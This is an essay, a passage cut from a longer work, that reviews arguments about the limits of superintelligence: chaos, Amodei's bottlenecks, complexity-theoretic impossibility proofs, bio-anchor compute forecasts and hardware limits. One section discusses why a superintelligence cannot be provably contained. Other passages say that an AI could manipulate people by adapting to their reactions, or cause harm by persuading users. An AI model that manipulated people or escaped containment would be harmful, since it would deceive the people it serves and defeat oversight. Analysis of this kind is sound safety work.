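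One comment gives real examples of this. Experimental fusion reactors called tokamaks contain a chaotic plasma that would escape within milliseconds if fast control systems didn't keep adjusting for its movements. A pendulum will balance upside down without any measurements if a motor shakes its pivot fast enough. The commenter argues more generally that speed, accurate prediction and powerful interventions can substitute for one another.

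Control requires access to the system that is fast enough to act before the errors grow. The same commenter argues that if a butterfly's wings can cause a hurricane, they could also prevent one. But someone would have to know which flap to make, and without frequent measurements and corrections that is as hard as the original forecast. The commenter also makes a more practical suggestion, that governments could change tax and insurance rules decades ahead so that fewer people build houses on the coast. That requires only the statistics of hurricanes, which are much easier to predict than the path of a particular one.

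An agent can also pursue its goal in another way. Someone who only wanted a high score could open the back of the pinball machine or pay a professional to play.

A different commenter argued that even a perfect Go player will lose to an average one who gets enough extra stones at the start, so intelligence can't make up for every lack of information and equipment. That is true, but it doesn't tell us how big the handicap is in any real contest. Someone else replied that an AI system needs only to beat people, and that a pinball player with a professional's skill who never got tired or distracted would win almost every tournament. This commenter also said that people are trying to give AI systems as many such advantages as they can.

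Chaos also doesn't make planning useless in general. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* points out that people plan successfully in the same chaotic world, so an argument that chaos rules out superintelligence would rule out human intelligence too. To show that a superintelligence couldn't do much better than people, someone would have to show that people have already found most of the patterns there are. Heninger and Johnson don't claim this. They think many tasks can still be done much better than humans do them, and that a superintelligence might find patterns we have missed.

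*Superintelligence is not omniscience* suggests that chaos in the brain could make people harder to manipulate. One reader agreed in a reply that chaos could prevent anyone from forecasting a particular person's exact thoughts days ahead, but said it was crazy to expect such a forecast anyway. A manipulator rarely needs one, because it can watch how the person reacts and change its approach.

### Amodei's limits on what intelligence can do

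In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, imagines "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", made up of millions of copies of an AI system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He doesn't think it would transform the world within days, but he also rejects the idea that social obstacles or a lack of data would keep it from adding much.

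Amodei borrows a question from economics. An air force that is short of planes gains nothing by hiring more pilots, and in the same way, more intelligence may not help with a task that is short of something else. He lists five things that could be in short supply or get in the way:

- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
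- **Data.** Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- **Complexity.** Even a very powerful AI system could predict a chaotic system only slightly further ahead than today's computers can.
- **People.** Laws, habits and governments slow things down, as with the rules for clinical trials.
- **The laws of physics.** Nothing travels faster than light, for example.

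He expects most of these limits to loosen with time, though not the laws of physics. An AI system can't analyse data that don't exist, but it could help build a bigger particle accelerator, or find a way to learn from cells in a dish what researchers now learn from experiments on live animals.

Amodei also thinks people sometimes blame a lack of data when they are really short of ideas. Biologists knew about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, in the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. He guesses that many more talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as fast. But testing a discovery can still be slow. One of the pinball commenters notes that people can design an mRNA vaccine in two days but may need a year or more to test, manufacture and approve it.

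Amodei has since become more specific about timing. In the Dwarkesh Podcast interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he said the country of geniuses was only a few years away and discussed how AI would spread through the economy. His later essay *The Adolescence of Technology* is about AI's dangers. Zvi, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, found it entirely consistent with what Amodei had said before.

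Amodei expects AI systems to help build better ones, but thinks this will matter less than people imagine because the other limits will still apply. A critic in *Dario Amodei — Machines of Loving Grace* doubts that anyone can confidently rule out ways to speed up or get round most of those limits. Amodei largely agrees that such ways exist, so the two differ mainly over how long it would take to find them. His list of limits is a good guide to what to check for a given task, but it doesn't include a way to calculate the delay.

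## Proofs that human-level AI is impossible or intractable

Amodei's limits would delay AI systems, though nobody can calculate by how much. Other critics claim there is a mathematical proof either that machines can't match human intelligence or that building one that does would take more computation than anyone will ever have. Most of the theorems they rely on are correct, but people dispute whether theorems about every possible input, or about inputs that grow without limit, apply to the particular task of building an AI system.

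### A table of every conversation

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a conversation by looking up a sensible reply to everything the two sides have typed so far. Aaronson's table of conversations up to 10²⁰ bits long is a later version of the same idea. Block wanted to show that intelligent behaviour doesn't prove intelligence, since this machine would pass the Turing test without thinking. But his machine also counts against the claim that no machine could pass.

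An alphabet of 30 symbols allows 30¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10¹⁴⁷⁷, possible conversations of 1,000 characters, while the observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms.

The machine could use a smaller table, because it needs only one reply to each thing the judge might type. If the judge types half of the characters, about 10⁷³⁹ entries are enough. If the judge also sticks to ordinary English, which carries roughly one bit of information per character by Shannon's later estimate, the number falls to 2⁵⁰⁰, or about 3 × 10¹⁵⁰. But the judge may type nonsense, and a table that allowed for this and stored one entry per atom would run out of atoms after the judge had typed 54 characters.

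In 2014 the computer scientist Stuart Shieber defended the Turing test against Block by arguing that no memorising machine in our universe could pass a test of any reasonable length. The universe can hold only a limited number of entries, and because no signal travels faster than light, the machine could not retrieve the right entry from too large a table before the judge gave up waiting. A real machine that passed a long test would therefore have to do something cleverer than look up its replies.

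Shieber's argument rules out one way of passing the test. Showing that no program could pass requires ruling out all the others as well.

### Why critics need an argument about cost

Because computability theory can't rule out the table, Aaronson says, such a critic has to argue that every program that passes the Turing test would need far too much time, memory or code.

This is a problem for an argument by the philosopher John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose. Gödel's incompleteness theorem shows that a consistent set of formal rules that covers arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. Lucas and Penrose argued that a computer following fixed rules can therefore never establish that its own rules are consistent, but that human mathematicians can establish such things.

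Critics replied that the theorem doesn't apply to a computer that sometimes makes mistakes, as people do. Mathematicians also can't reliably tell whether a formal system is consistent. Gottlob Frege trusted his own system of logic until Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in it. Aaronson's more basic objection is that any examination of a mathematician that ends after a finite time has a finite table of good answers, so some program could pass it.

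Penrose replied that a computer might happen to give the right answers without understanding them, but that this is absurdly unlikely. Aaronson considers this a retreat, because Penrose had set out to find a task that people can do and computers can't. If we have to look inside the computer to tell whether it understands, computability theory won't help, since it concerns only which outputs are possible.

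Aaronson suggests that Penrose could better reply that the table grows exponentially with the length of the conversation, and that perhaps every program that passes the test has the same problem. If so, no computer in the observable universe could simulate a human brain. Aaronson knows of no compelling evidence for this, and he sees little hope of a proof even if it is true. Mathematicians haven't proved P ≠ NP, which is a much better-defined claim, and they have shown that several broad families of proof techniques can't settle it.

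Language models are some evidence against the idea that human-like conversation requires exponential resources. Many published models fit in a file of less than a terabyte, or 8 × 10¹² bits, and can hold a conversation of far more than 1,000 characters. In the standard design, computation grows roughly as the square of the conversation's length. Running such a model therefore doesn't take exponential resources, though only tests can show whether its replies would fool a determined judge for hours.

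### Naam's argument from rising difficulty

In 2014 the technologist and novelist Ramez Naam argued against a narrower idea, that an AI system could rapidly redesign itself into something far more intelligent than people, on the grounds that further improvements become increasingly difficult. *Complexity no Bar to AI*, an essay by Gwern, quotes two of his blog posts at length and replies to them.

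Naam observes that the difficulty of most interesting problems grows much faster than their size. A dollar buys trillions of times more computing power than it did when computational chemistry began in the 1950s, yet the subject is still hard. If designing intelligence is similar, each improvement will take more work than the last.

In his example, the difficulty of designing a system rises with the square of the system's intelligence. He says that an AI system twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a successor only 70 per cent as intelligent as itself. Doubling the designer's ability multiplies the intelligence of the system it can design by √2, or about 1.41, which is about 70 per cent of 2. But this calculation assumes that the team could only build a system as intelligent as itself, although in the example it has already built one twice as intelligent.

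Naam's second post avoids the error by assuming that a designer of intelligence 1 can build a system of intelligence 2. A designer of intelligence x can then build a system of intelligence 2√x. The successors reach 2.8, 3.4, 3.7 and 3.8, but never pass 4. If difficulty rose only in proportion to intelligence, each system would be twice as intelligent as the one before, without limit. Naam concludes that almost any steeper rise in difficulty prevents runaway growth.

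Gwern objects that this assumes fixed resources, and Naam mentions leaving out general improvements in hardware. If each new system has twice the computing power of the last, and doubling computing power helps as much as doubling intelligence, then the same rule for difficulty gives the sequence 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. This growth could still be slow, because someone has to build the extra computers. The outcome depends on the supply of hardware and on how steeply the difficulty rises, which nobody has measured.

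Naam thinks the difficulty might even rise exponentially. He mentions exact solutions to the travelling salesman problem (finding the shortest route through a set of cities), simulations of quantum systems and some kinds of protein folding. Gwern replies that the theorems about such problems generally concern methods that must give an exact answer for every input.

With a trillion steps, Bellman's method can find the shortest route through 30 cities. Yet Gwern cites an exact solution for 85,900 cities, and a route through 1,904,711 cities that is within 0.0474 per cent of the shortest possible. Researchers can establish this without finding the shortest route, by calculating a length that no route can be shorter than. These calculations also let them rule out huge numbers of routes without examining each one, much as alpha-beta pruning does in chess. This isn't guaranteed to work quickly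 on every map.

AlphaFold 2 later got around the difficulty in Naam's protein example for most natural proteins. Engineers can also change the problem to make it easier. For example, a warehouse robot that navigates poorly will work well enough if the owner puts barcodes on the floor.

Nathan Myhrvold, a former Microsoft chief technology officer, argued that because some mathematical problems will always be hard for computers, people who can work on them need never worry about running out of work. Gwern points out that chess and Go are hard in the same sense, and computers already beat people at both. A problem that is hard for every computer is presumably hard for people too.

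Complexity theorists ignore constant factors such as hardware speed, so two agents whose computing needs grow at the same rate can still perform very differently. Gwern notes that careful programming and specialised chips can make a program several orders of magnitude faster. But extra speed hardly helps a method that takes exponential time, so this reply is weak against Naam's exponential cases.

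Small advantages can also have large effects. Someone who wins 55 per cent of games will win a match of 101 games about 84 per cent of the time, and a match of 1,001 games almost always. Gwern argues that the benefits of slightly better decisions can compound, and that people can run many copies of an AI system. He quotes Aaronson's remark that robots would need only better rules of thumb than ours to defeat humanity, not fast solutions to all NP problems. But advantages don't always compound. For example, a delivery company whose routes are 0.05 per cent shorter saves about 0.05 per cent of its fuel.

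Gwern's replies show that complexity theory doesn't rule out rapid self-improvement. Naam could still be right that each step gets harder, for reasons unrelated to NP-hardness.

### The Ingenia Theorem

The mathematician Gil Kalai pointed out to Aaronson that even if an efficient program that passes the Turing test exists, finding it might take exponential resources.

Gödel had a similar doubt about evolution. In a 1972 letter, he predicted a mathematical proof that the laws of physics were overwhelmingly unlikely to form a human body from randomly scattered particles within geological time. Aaronson sees no reason to prefer this intuition to the consensus among biologists. If a complicated object had to assemble itself by chance, the expected time would grow exponentially with the number of parts. Evolution works by selection instead, and in simulations it often finds good solutions in a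 number of steps that grows only polynomially. Aaronson adds that complexity theorists are far from being able to calculate whether four billion years is a reasonable time for a brain to evolve.

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) claim to have found the kind of proof that Kalai's suggestion would need. They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who wants to use examples of human behaviour to produce a program that behaves like a person.

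A situation s is a string of n bits, and a behaviour is a string of m bits. In each situation, people might do any of several things, which make up the set B<sub>s</sub>. The set B contains all possible behaviours. The engineer draws examples from a distribution D, each pairing a situation with something a person might do in it. The task is to find a program A of at most K bits for which

Pr[A(s) ∈ B<sub>s</sub>] ≥ |B<sub>s</sub>| / |B| + ε(n)

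The left side is the probability that A responds to a new situation as a person might. The fraction is the probability that a random behaviour matches what a person might do, so A has to beat chance by ε(n).

This standard is very low. The margin ε(n) can shrink as situations get more complicated, but no faster than some fixed power of 1/n. If one behaviour in four is human-like, a situation takes 1,000 bits to describe and ε(n) is 1/n, a score of 25.1 per cent is enough. The learning method may also fail on most attempts, as long as its chance of success doesn't shrink too quickly. The examples contain no errors, the engineer can use any present or future method, and some program that meets the standard exists. But the method has to finish in a polynomial number of steps.

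The proof relies on another problem, called Perfect-vs-Chance. Each example pairs a string of n bits, x, with a single bit, y. Either some efficient program of at most k bits always predicts y from x, or no program of that size does noticeably better than guessing, and the problem is to find out which.

The two cases can be hard to tell apart, even though they are so different. Suppose a cipher with a secret 128-bit key computes y from x. A short program that contains the key predicts every bit, but without the key the bits look like coin tosses. Finding the key by trial could take up to 2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10³⁸, attempts. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022, using a different construction, that Perfect-vs-Chance is NP-hard.

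If somebody had a fast learning method for the engineer's task, they could use it to solve Perfect-vs-Chance as follows:

1. Treat each string x as a situation and each bit y as the human response, and run the learning method on the examples.
2. Test the resulting program on fresh examples.
3. Repeat both steps many times and keep the best score.
4. If the best score is clearly above one half, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise, answer that none does.

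Suppose a perfect program exists, and each run of the learning method has a 1 in 100 chance of finding a program that predicts 51 per cent of the bits correctly. The chance that 1,000 runs all fail is about 1 in 23,000, and a million fresh examples are more than enough to tell 51 per cent from 50. If no program beats chance, the method can't find one that does. Running the method repeatedly and testing the results therefore almost certainly gives the right answer in both cases. A fast learning method would thus solve an NP-hard problem quickly, so van Rooij and colleagues conclude that no such method exists, a result they call the Ingenia Theorem.

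They conclude from it that AI systems created in the next few decades are astronomically unlikely to resemble a human mind, or even one coherent part of a mind. They call existing systems "decoys" that behave unlike people in exponentially many situations, and think anyone who finds them very human-like hasn't tested them hard enough. They also argue that building a mind piece by piece wouldn't work, because putting the pieces together efficiently would solve the original problem, which they consider intractable.

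They also call the task provably infeasible, which is too strong because the proof assumes P ≠ NP. Most specialists accept that assumption, though, so a better question is whether the proof is about human behaviour.

### Guerzhoy's objection

Guerzhoy (2024) argues in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that the proof by van Rooij and colleagues doesn't concern human behaviour. In their verbal description of the engineer's task, D is the distribution of human behaviour, but in the proof it can be any distribution that a computer can sample from quickly. The examples in Perfect-vs-Chance might come from a cipher, and the reduction would fail for a method that was excellent at learning human behaviour but useless on ciphers.

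The proof works if the learning method has to succeed on every such distribution, but then it shows only that some easily computed functions are too hard to learn from examples. Computer scientists have broadly known this since Leslie Valiant's work in 1984.

To illustrate the mistake, Guerzhoy replaces human behaviour with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The mathematics stays the same, so the argument would also imply that learning to label the photographs is intractable, but a neural network learned to do so in 2012.

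Guerzhoy adds a clearly solvable case to answer the possible objection that the network only seems to have solved the problem. A computer has to learn to tell whether the average brightness of an image is above or below 128, on a scale from 0 to 255. If it already compares images by average brightness, it only has to find the dividing line. After 1,000 labelled examples, the gap between the brightest "below" image and the darkest "above" image will contain, on average, only about 0.2 per cent of new images. The argument of van Rooij and colleagues would imply that this task is intractable too.

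Guerzhoy compares the mistake to calling one particular satisfiability problem intractable because satisfiability in general is NP-complete. If every condition in that problem involves at most two variables, a fast method will solve it.

Van Rooij and colleagues' result isn't a lower bound on the difficulty of the real task, though they say their generous assumptions make it a reliable one. Assuming perfect data and a low standard for success makes the task easier, but requiring the method to learn from any distribution makes it harder, possibly by far more.

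### Could a better proof work?

One could try to repair the proof by arguing that human behaviour is so varied that its distribution is almost arbitrary. Guerzhoy finds this implausible, because human chess moves follow the rules of chess and natural images have a regular structure. Requiring that a computer can sample from the distribution quickly doesn't even exclude gibberish that no person would produce.

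A more promising argument is that people can carry out almost any algorithm with pen and paper, so human behaviour includes tasks such as encrypting a message by hand. Guerzhoy replies that learning may become much easier if the training examples include the written steps. If the examples leave out something essential, such as a secret key, nobody can predict the result, so the failure is not specific to AI.

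The low standard that van Rooij and colleagues set also undermines this repair. If 1 per cent of situations involved ciphers, a program could guess in those and still comfortably beat chance by doing well in the other 99 per cent.

A successful proof would also have to account for inductive bias, the assumptions that a learning method makes about which patterns are likely. Suppose a hidden rule assigns 0 or 1 to each of the eight possible strings of three bits, and a learner has seen seven of the answers. Two rules still fit, one for each possible eighth answer. If all rules are equally likely, no learner can predict the eighth answer better than chance. This is an example of the No Free Lunch theorems, which show that no learning method is better than another when averaged over all possible problems.

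Real problems are not arbitrary. Convolutional neural networks, for example, look for the same small patterns all over a picture, and this bias makes them especially easy to train on photographs. Guerzhoy grants that nobody may ever find a good bias for learning human behaviour, but he knows of no proof that nobody will.

Children are a reason to think that a suitable bias exists. Starting from what their genes provide, they learn within a few years to talk and act like the people around them. Van Rooij and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that human thinking is computation. If so, a child's brain runs a method that can learn human behaviour, even if it would fail on ciphers. But evolution may have needed a very long time to produce that method, so the example doesn't show that engineers will find one soon.

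Even a correct proof about human behaviour might not apply at the problem sizes that matter in practice. Van Rooij and colleagues accept that learning may be practical for very simple situations, but say that it will take astronomical resources at real-world complexity. NP-hardness doesn't establish how complex a situation must be before learning becomes impractical. Aaronson doubts that it makes sense to extend the Turing test to arbitrarily long conversations, since people can talk for only a limited time.

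Van Rooij and colleagues' claim that current systems fail to meet even the low standard they set is hard to believe for any ordinary test. An alphabet of 30 symbols allows about 6 × 10¹⁴ ten-character replies. If a million of them were suitable answers to a question, a random reply would be suitable about once in 600 million tries. A language model that answered one question in a thousand sensibly would do far better.

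They could reply that the standard concerns what happens as n grows without limit, which no finite set of tests can settle. If so, the mistakes people find in today's systems don't confirm the theorem either.

The theorem also concerns resemblance to people, which is different from ability. A chess program can beat every human player with moves that no human would make, and AlphaZero learned chess without examples of human play. So even if imitating people from examples were intractable, a machine might still learn to do their work as well as they do.

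The theorem still influences advice to psychologists. In 2026 van Rooij and Guest repeated their conclusion in *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence*. They warn against mistaking AI systems for theories of the mind, or for minds, and recommend using computational models to study what a theory can and can't explain. That advice is sensible with or without the theorem, because a system can predict what people will do without working the way they do.

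### Containing a superintelligence

Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues also used undecidability in a 2021 paper on AI safety. They argued that nobody can guarantee that a superintelligence will stay contained, because no program can decide in every case whether another program will harm people. *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021) lists this result as "uncontainability", alongside the No Free Lunch theorems and the unpredictability of superhuman AI.

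For any harmless program T, we can write a new program that runs T and then, if T stops, does something harmful, such as opening a dam. The new program causes harm only if T stops. Anyone who could always tell whether a program would cause harm could therefore always tell whether a program would stop, which is impossible.

An undecidable general problem can still have many decidable instances. For example, anyone who reads a program that only prints one number and stops can see that it won't open a dam. Engineers can also choose designs that are easier to check. In 2009, researchers completed a computer-checked proof that seL4, the core of an operating system, does what its specification requires.

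A safety check can refuse every program it can't show to be harmless. Such a check never approves a harmful program, but it will reject some harmless ones. The undecidability theorem rules out a check that makes neither mistake. Someone deciding whether to switch on a superintelligence may accept a check that is too strict, but the check is useless if it rejects every system worth having.

The theorem also has little to do with intelligence. In the 1980s Fred Cohen used a similar argument to show that no program can perfectly detect computer viruses, but people still find antivirus software useful. That comparison is only partly reassuring, because a single failure to contain a superintelligence might be disastrous.

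In practice, nobody has a definition of harm precise enough for a computer to check, especially if a system could cause harm by persuading its users to do something. Nobody knows how to prove much about what a large neural network will do, either. Engineers would face both difficulties even if the general problem were decidable.

### Limits that apply to people too

These theorems do rule some things out. No learning method works on every source of data, and if P ≠ NP, no AI system running on ordinary computers will quickly and exactly solve every instance of an NP-hard problem.

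If an ordinary computer can efficiently simulate a brain, any theorem about what efficient programs can't do also applies to people, so it doesn't show that AI will fall short of human intelligence. To show that, a critic would also need to find something that brains do and efficient programs can't. Van Rooij and colleagues avoid this problem by arguing that a human-level program is hard to find, whether or not it is easy to run. Their argument requires a theorem about finding that particular program.

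Encryption sets clearer limits. In a one-time pad, the sender shifts each letter of a message by a random secret amount and never uses the same shifts again. A five-letter result could equally stand for HELLO or APPLE, so even unlimited computing power can't recover the message without more information. Ordinary ciphers rely instead on the amount of computation needed to break them. A computer that tried 10¹⁸ keys a second would need about ten trillion years to try every 128-bit key, and as far as anyone knows, no ordinary computer can break the best of these ciphers much faster.

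But someone who wants to read a message may not need to break the cipher. Gwern lists methods the US National Security Agency used, according to documents leaked by Edward Snowden. The agency intercepted computers in the post and planted bugs in them, tapped private cables between data centres, and exploited mistakes in software. None of these methods required a mathematical breakthrough, so a proof that the cipher was secure would not have prevented them.

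## Forecasts from hypothetical compute and from hardware limits

Theorems about hard problems don't establish how much computation it would take to build a human-level AI system, so anyone forecasting a date has to estimate the amount some other way. Some forecasters suppose that compute is abundant, ask what people could build with it, and then work back to the amounts people might soon have. Others expect hardware to stop improving before AI reaches human level.

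### Anchors in nature

In 2020 Open Philanthropy asked its researcher Ajeya Cotra when human-level AI would arrive, according to Scott Alexander's *Biological Anchors* on Astral Codex Ten. She estimated how much compute it would take to train a "transformative" model with the methods of the time. In the AXRP podcast interview *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), she defined such a model as software with as much impact as the industrial revolution, specifically software that would make the economy double every two and a half years instead of every 25.

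Nobody had trained such a model, so Cotra looked for comparisons in nature. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* lists her six "biological anchors".

The lifetime anchor is the computation that a brain does between birth and age 32. At roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for 10⁹ seconds, that comes to 10²⁴ FLOP. Taken literally as an estimate of the compute needed to train transformative AI, this figure is too low, because Google's language model PaLM took 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train in 2022 and did not transform the economy.

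The evolution anchor is the total computation done by all animal brains since the first neurons. According to CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, Cotra assumed that about 10²¹ animals were alive at any time and that the average one had a brain like a nematode worm's. Her median was 10⁴¹ FLOP, or about 3,000 FLOP/s per animal over a billion years (3 × 10¹⁶ seconds). She gave this anchor a 10 per cent weight.

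The genome anchor supposes a model with about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, which is roughly 750 million.

Cotra gave the most weight to three anchors based on neural networks. These start from a model that does about as much computation per second as a brain, then use measured trends to estimate how many training examples a model of that size needs. They differ in the "horizon", which is how much experience the model needs before anyone can tell whether a small change has made it better or worse. If the model uses 10¹⁶ FLOP for each second of experience and needs 22 trillion examples (Cotra's median), training takes 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP with a horizon of one second, 2 × 10³⁴ with a horizon of a day, and 7 × 10³⁶ with a horizon of a year.

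She combined the anchors into one probability distribution with a median of about 10³⁵ FLOP and assigned a 10 per cent probability to all of them being too low.

### From FLOP to a date

GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP to train, so Cotra's median was a trillion times higher. The gap would close as companies spent more, each dollar bought more computation, and better algorithms got more out of each FLOP. Multiplying these three trends gives the growth in "effective compute".

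If effective compute grows by a constant factor each year, the time needed is

years = log₁₀(compute needed / compute available) / log₁₀(yearly growth) = log₁₀(10³⁵ / 10²³) / log₁₀(3.6) = 12 / 0.556 ≈ 22

That gives a date of about 2042. In his 2026 retrospective, Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander attributes the growth factor of 3.6 used here to Cotra's forecast. Cotra's own median was a little after 2050 because she didn't assume constant growth, and spending in particular can't keep multiplying forever.

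### The Compute Fairy

In *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* (an OOM is an order of magnitude), Kokotajlo (2021) asked whether 10³⁵ FLOP deserved to be the median. He imagined that a Compute Fairy visits Earth in 2016 and makes every computer a trillion times faster, with memory and bandwidth to match. The leading companies can then use 10³⁵ FLOP on a model instead of 10²³. He asked what they could build by the end of 2020 with the ideas they had.

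OmegaStar, one of five projects Kokotajlo proposed, would be a larger version of AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II. It would have ten million times as many parameters, making it about the size of a human brain. It would practise each of 30,000 games for as long as AlphaStar practised one, using only a tenth of the compute budget. The rest could be used for predicting text, images and video.

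Amp(GPT-7) would be a language model with 10¹⁷ parameters, trained on 10¹⁷ pieces of data. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each piece of data, for a total of 6 × 10³⁴ FLOP (Kokotajlo rounds it down to 10³⁴). Users would arrange copies of the model into "bureaucracies", in which some copies divide up a task, some do the parts and others check the results. Fifty thousand bureaucracies would compete over 50,000 generations, each making 100 million calls to the model per generation. A commenter noticed that Kokotajlo's total allows only one token per call. At 100 tokens per call, the competition would take 5 × 10³⁶ FLOP, which is 50 times the budget of 10³⁵.

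In the Crystal Nights scenario, programmers would rerun evolution in a virtual world. Cotra estimated that this would take 10⁴¹ FLOP, so the programmers would have to be a million times more efficient than nature to stay within the hypothetical compute budget. Kokotajlo thought they might manage it by starting with large-brained animals, reducing how much food large brains require, and rewarding puzzle-solving directly.

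Skunkworks would design machines by simulation, using a million times more compute per simulation than engineers use now and testing 1,000 variants of a design over 1,000 generations. Kokotajlo was unsure how much this would matter. The extra detail would certainly help with some machines, but for a chemical method whose compute requirement grows as N⁷, a million times more compute allows only about seven times as many electrons.

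Neuromorph would run simulated brains with partly random wiring and base each new generation on the best ones. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, replied that a similar search for a nematode's 302 neurons would take about 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP and cost around $3, yet nobody seemed to have produced a working simulated worm. Kokotajlo answered that he wanted a brain that could learn, not a copy of a real one, and that worms may be harder to imitate per neuron because their genes can specify each neuron individually. He still considered Neuromorph the least likely of the five to succeed.

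He put the chance that something transformative would result at 90 per cent, and would have said 99 without allowing for other people's disagreement. After talking to people who gave lower figures, he added some ways it could fail. For example, he saw perhaps a 20 per cent chance that language models would stop improving predictably within the first six of the twelve orders of magnitude.

### Working back to smaller amounts

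Kokotajlo granted that some amount of compute would obviously be enough, citing the universal approximation theorem. He therefore asked about a specific amount, for which the answer could be no.

In a comment on *Review of Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*, he said he did not expect anyone to get a trillion times more compute. The thought experiment is a way to estimate one point on Cotra's distribution. She gave about a 50 per cent chance that 10³⁵ FLOP would be enough. If the right answer is 80 per cent and the distribution below that point keeps its shape, every probability below it rises by a factor of 1.6. Cotra's model gave a 30 per cent chance by a little after 2040, which becomes 48 per cent, so the median comes about ten years earlier.

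The chance that the first six orders of magnitude would be enough depends on how Kokotajlo's 90 per cent is spread over the twelve. It is 45 per cent if the spread is even, but very small if nearly all of the probability lies in the last two. The five projects can't show which is right, because he designed them to use the whole budget. To argue that less compute would be enough, he needs separate evidence about how existing systems improve as they grow, which he thinks the measured trends provide.

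Even so, asking what could be done with a fixed amount of compute is a useful check on the opposite method, which is to imagine a technology and then calculate how much compute it needs. That method may miss an easier way to use the same compute.

### Yudkowsky's 20 watts

In his 2021 essay *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky objected that we can learn very little about what a machine will need from the resources nature uses, because the machine will work differently. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody infers that AGI will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. He expected some new approach to AI to make the calculation irrelevant, and thought it would be a mistake to describe such a change as steady algorithmic progress.

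Chess and protein folding both support him. In each, people found a method that needed vastly less computation than the obvious one.

Karnofsky, in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, accepted most of the criticisms he had heard and still found the method useful for setting limits on the date. This use is reasonable, because if rerunning evolution would work and takes 10⁴¹ FLOP, the method that needs the least compute can't take more than that.

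But the bound holds only if the estimate includes all the computation that simulating evolution requires. *A concern about the evolutionary anchor of Ajeya Cotra* points out that the simulation would also have to include the animals' environment. If simulating each animal's surroundings took just a million FLOP/s, far less than a modern video game, the total would rise from 10⁴¹ to about 3 × 10⁴³ FLOP. An upper bound on the compute needed also gives no reason to pick 2050 as the most likely date.

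### What went wrong with 2050

Alexander's retrospective uses a 2025 review by John Crox, who compared Cotra's forecasts with what happened. Effective compute had grown by a factor of 10.7 a year, instead of the 3.6 she forecast. Cotra was close on spending and on the price of compute. She ignored the growing length of training runs, which made a modest difference. Her big mistake was to expect algorithms to become about 30 per cent more efficient each year, when their efficiency actually tripled each year.

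Cotra had relied mainly on one study of image recognition, in which the compute needed to match a 2012 system halved every 16 months. She then assumed slower progress, since nobody could directly optimise for a transformative task that didn't exist yet. Later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks, where more easy gains remain. Cotra had said that she spent less time on her estimate of algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model.

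The table applies the formula above to three possible requirements, starting from 10²³ FLOP in 2020.

| Compute needed | Date at 3.6× a year | Date at 10.7× a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁹ FLOP | 2031 | 2026 |
| 10³⁵ FLOP | 2042 | 2032 |
| 10⁴¹ FLOP | 2052 | 2037 |

Correcting the growth rate makes the middle date ten years earlier. At the slower rate, the compute requirement would have to change by a factor of a million to move the date that far. The critics who mocked the model's use of nematodes were therefore attacking a part that mattered less than they thought. Alexander finds that keeping only the most plausible anchor, a brain with a horizon of hours to days, barely changes the result.

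He gives some credit to several critics. The blogger Nostalgebraist had noticed in passing that the algorithmic estimate was flimsy. Marius Hobbhahn had said the model was overconfident because it used single values for poorly known quantities. Yudkowsky was right that 2050 was too late, though so far the gains have come from making deep learning bigger and better, and no new approach has replaced it.

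*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* (2026) disputes this division of the credit. It holds that Yudkowsky's point about method still stands, because estimating the compute required was the hard part and Cotra got it badly wrong. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten suspects that social pressure may have set the date, in which case a better figure for algorithms would only have led to adjustments elsewhere. People can now check the growth rate, but they can't check the compute requirement until somebody builds a transformative system and counts the FLOP used.

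Cotra soon moved her own forecast earlier. *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022) gave a 35 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2036 and 60 per cent by 2050, with a median of about 2040. Some of the evidence since 2020 had favoured later dates. Commenters on the update mention DeepMind's Chinchilla study, which found that a model 1,000 times larger needs about 1,000 times as much data, whereas the trend Cotra had used implied only 250 times as much. In early 2026 she decided that the forecasts she had published that January were already much too conservative.

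Kokotajlo kept Cotra's framework but replaced the biological anchors with his own estimate of the compute required. He later co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* gives 2029 as his median for the full automation of coding.

### Dettmers on distance and memory

Forecasts like these assume that compute will keep growing. Tim Dettmers, a computer scientist known for methods that let large models run on modest hardware, argues in *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (2025) that this growth can't continue for much longer. He accuses people who discuss AGI of treating computation as an abstract idea when it is a physical process.

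A chip has to bring data together before it can calculate with them. Smaller transistors make the calculation more efficient, but the data still have to travel, and Dettmers says the resources needed to move them rise with the square of the distance. Caches, the small stores of data on a chip, show the effect. The larger caches use the same technology as the smallest one but are slower, because they cover more area and lie farther from the circuits that do the arithmetic. Most of a modern chip is already memory. Dettmers says a manufacturer could easily make a chip that performs 10¹⁹ operations a second, but nobody could supply data fast enough to keep it busy.

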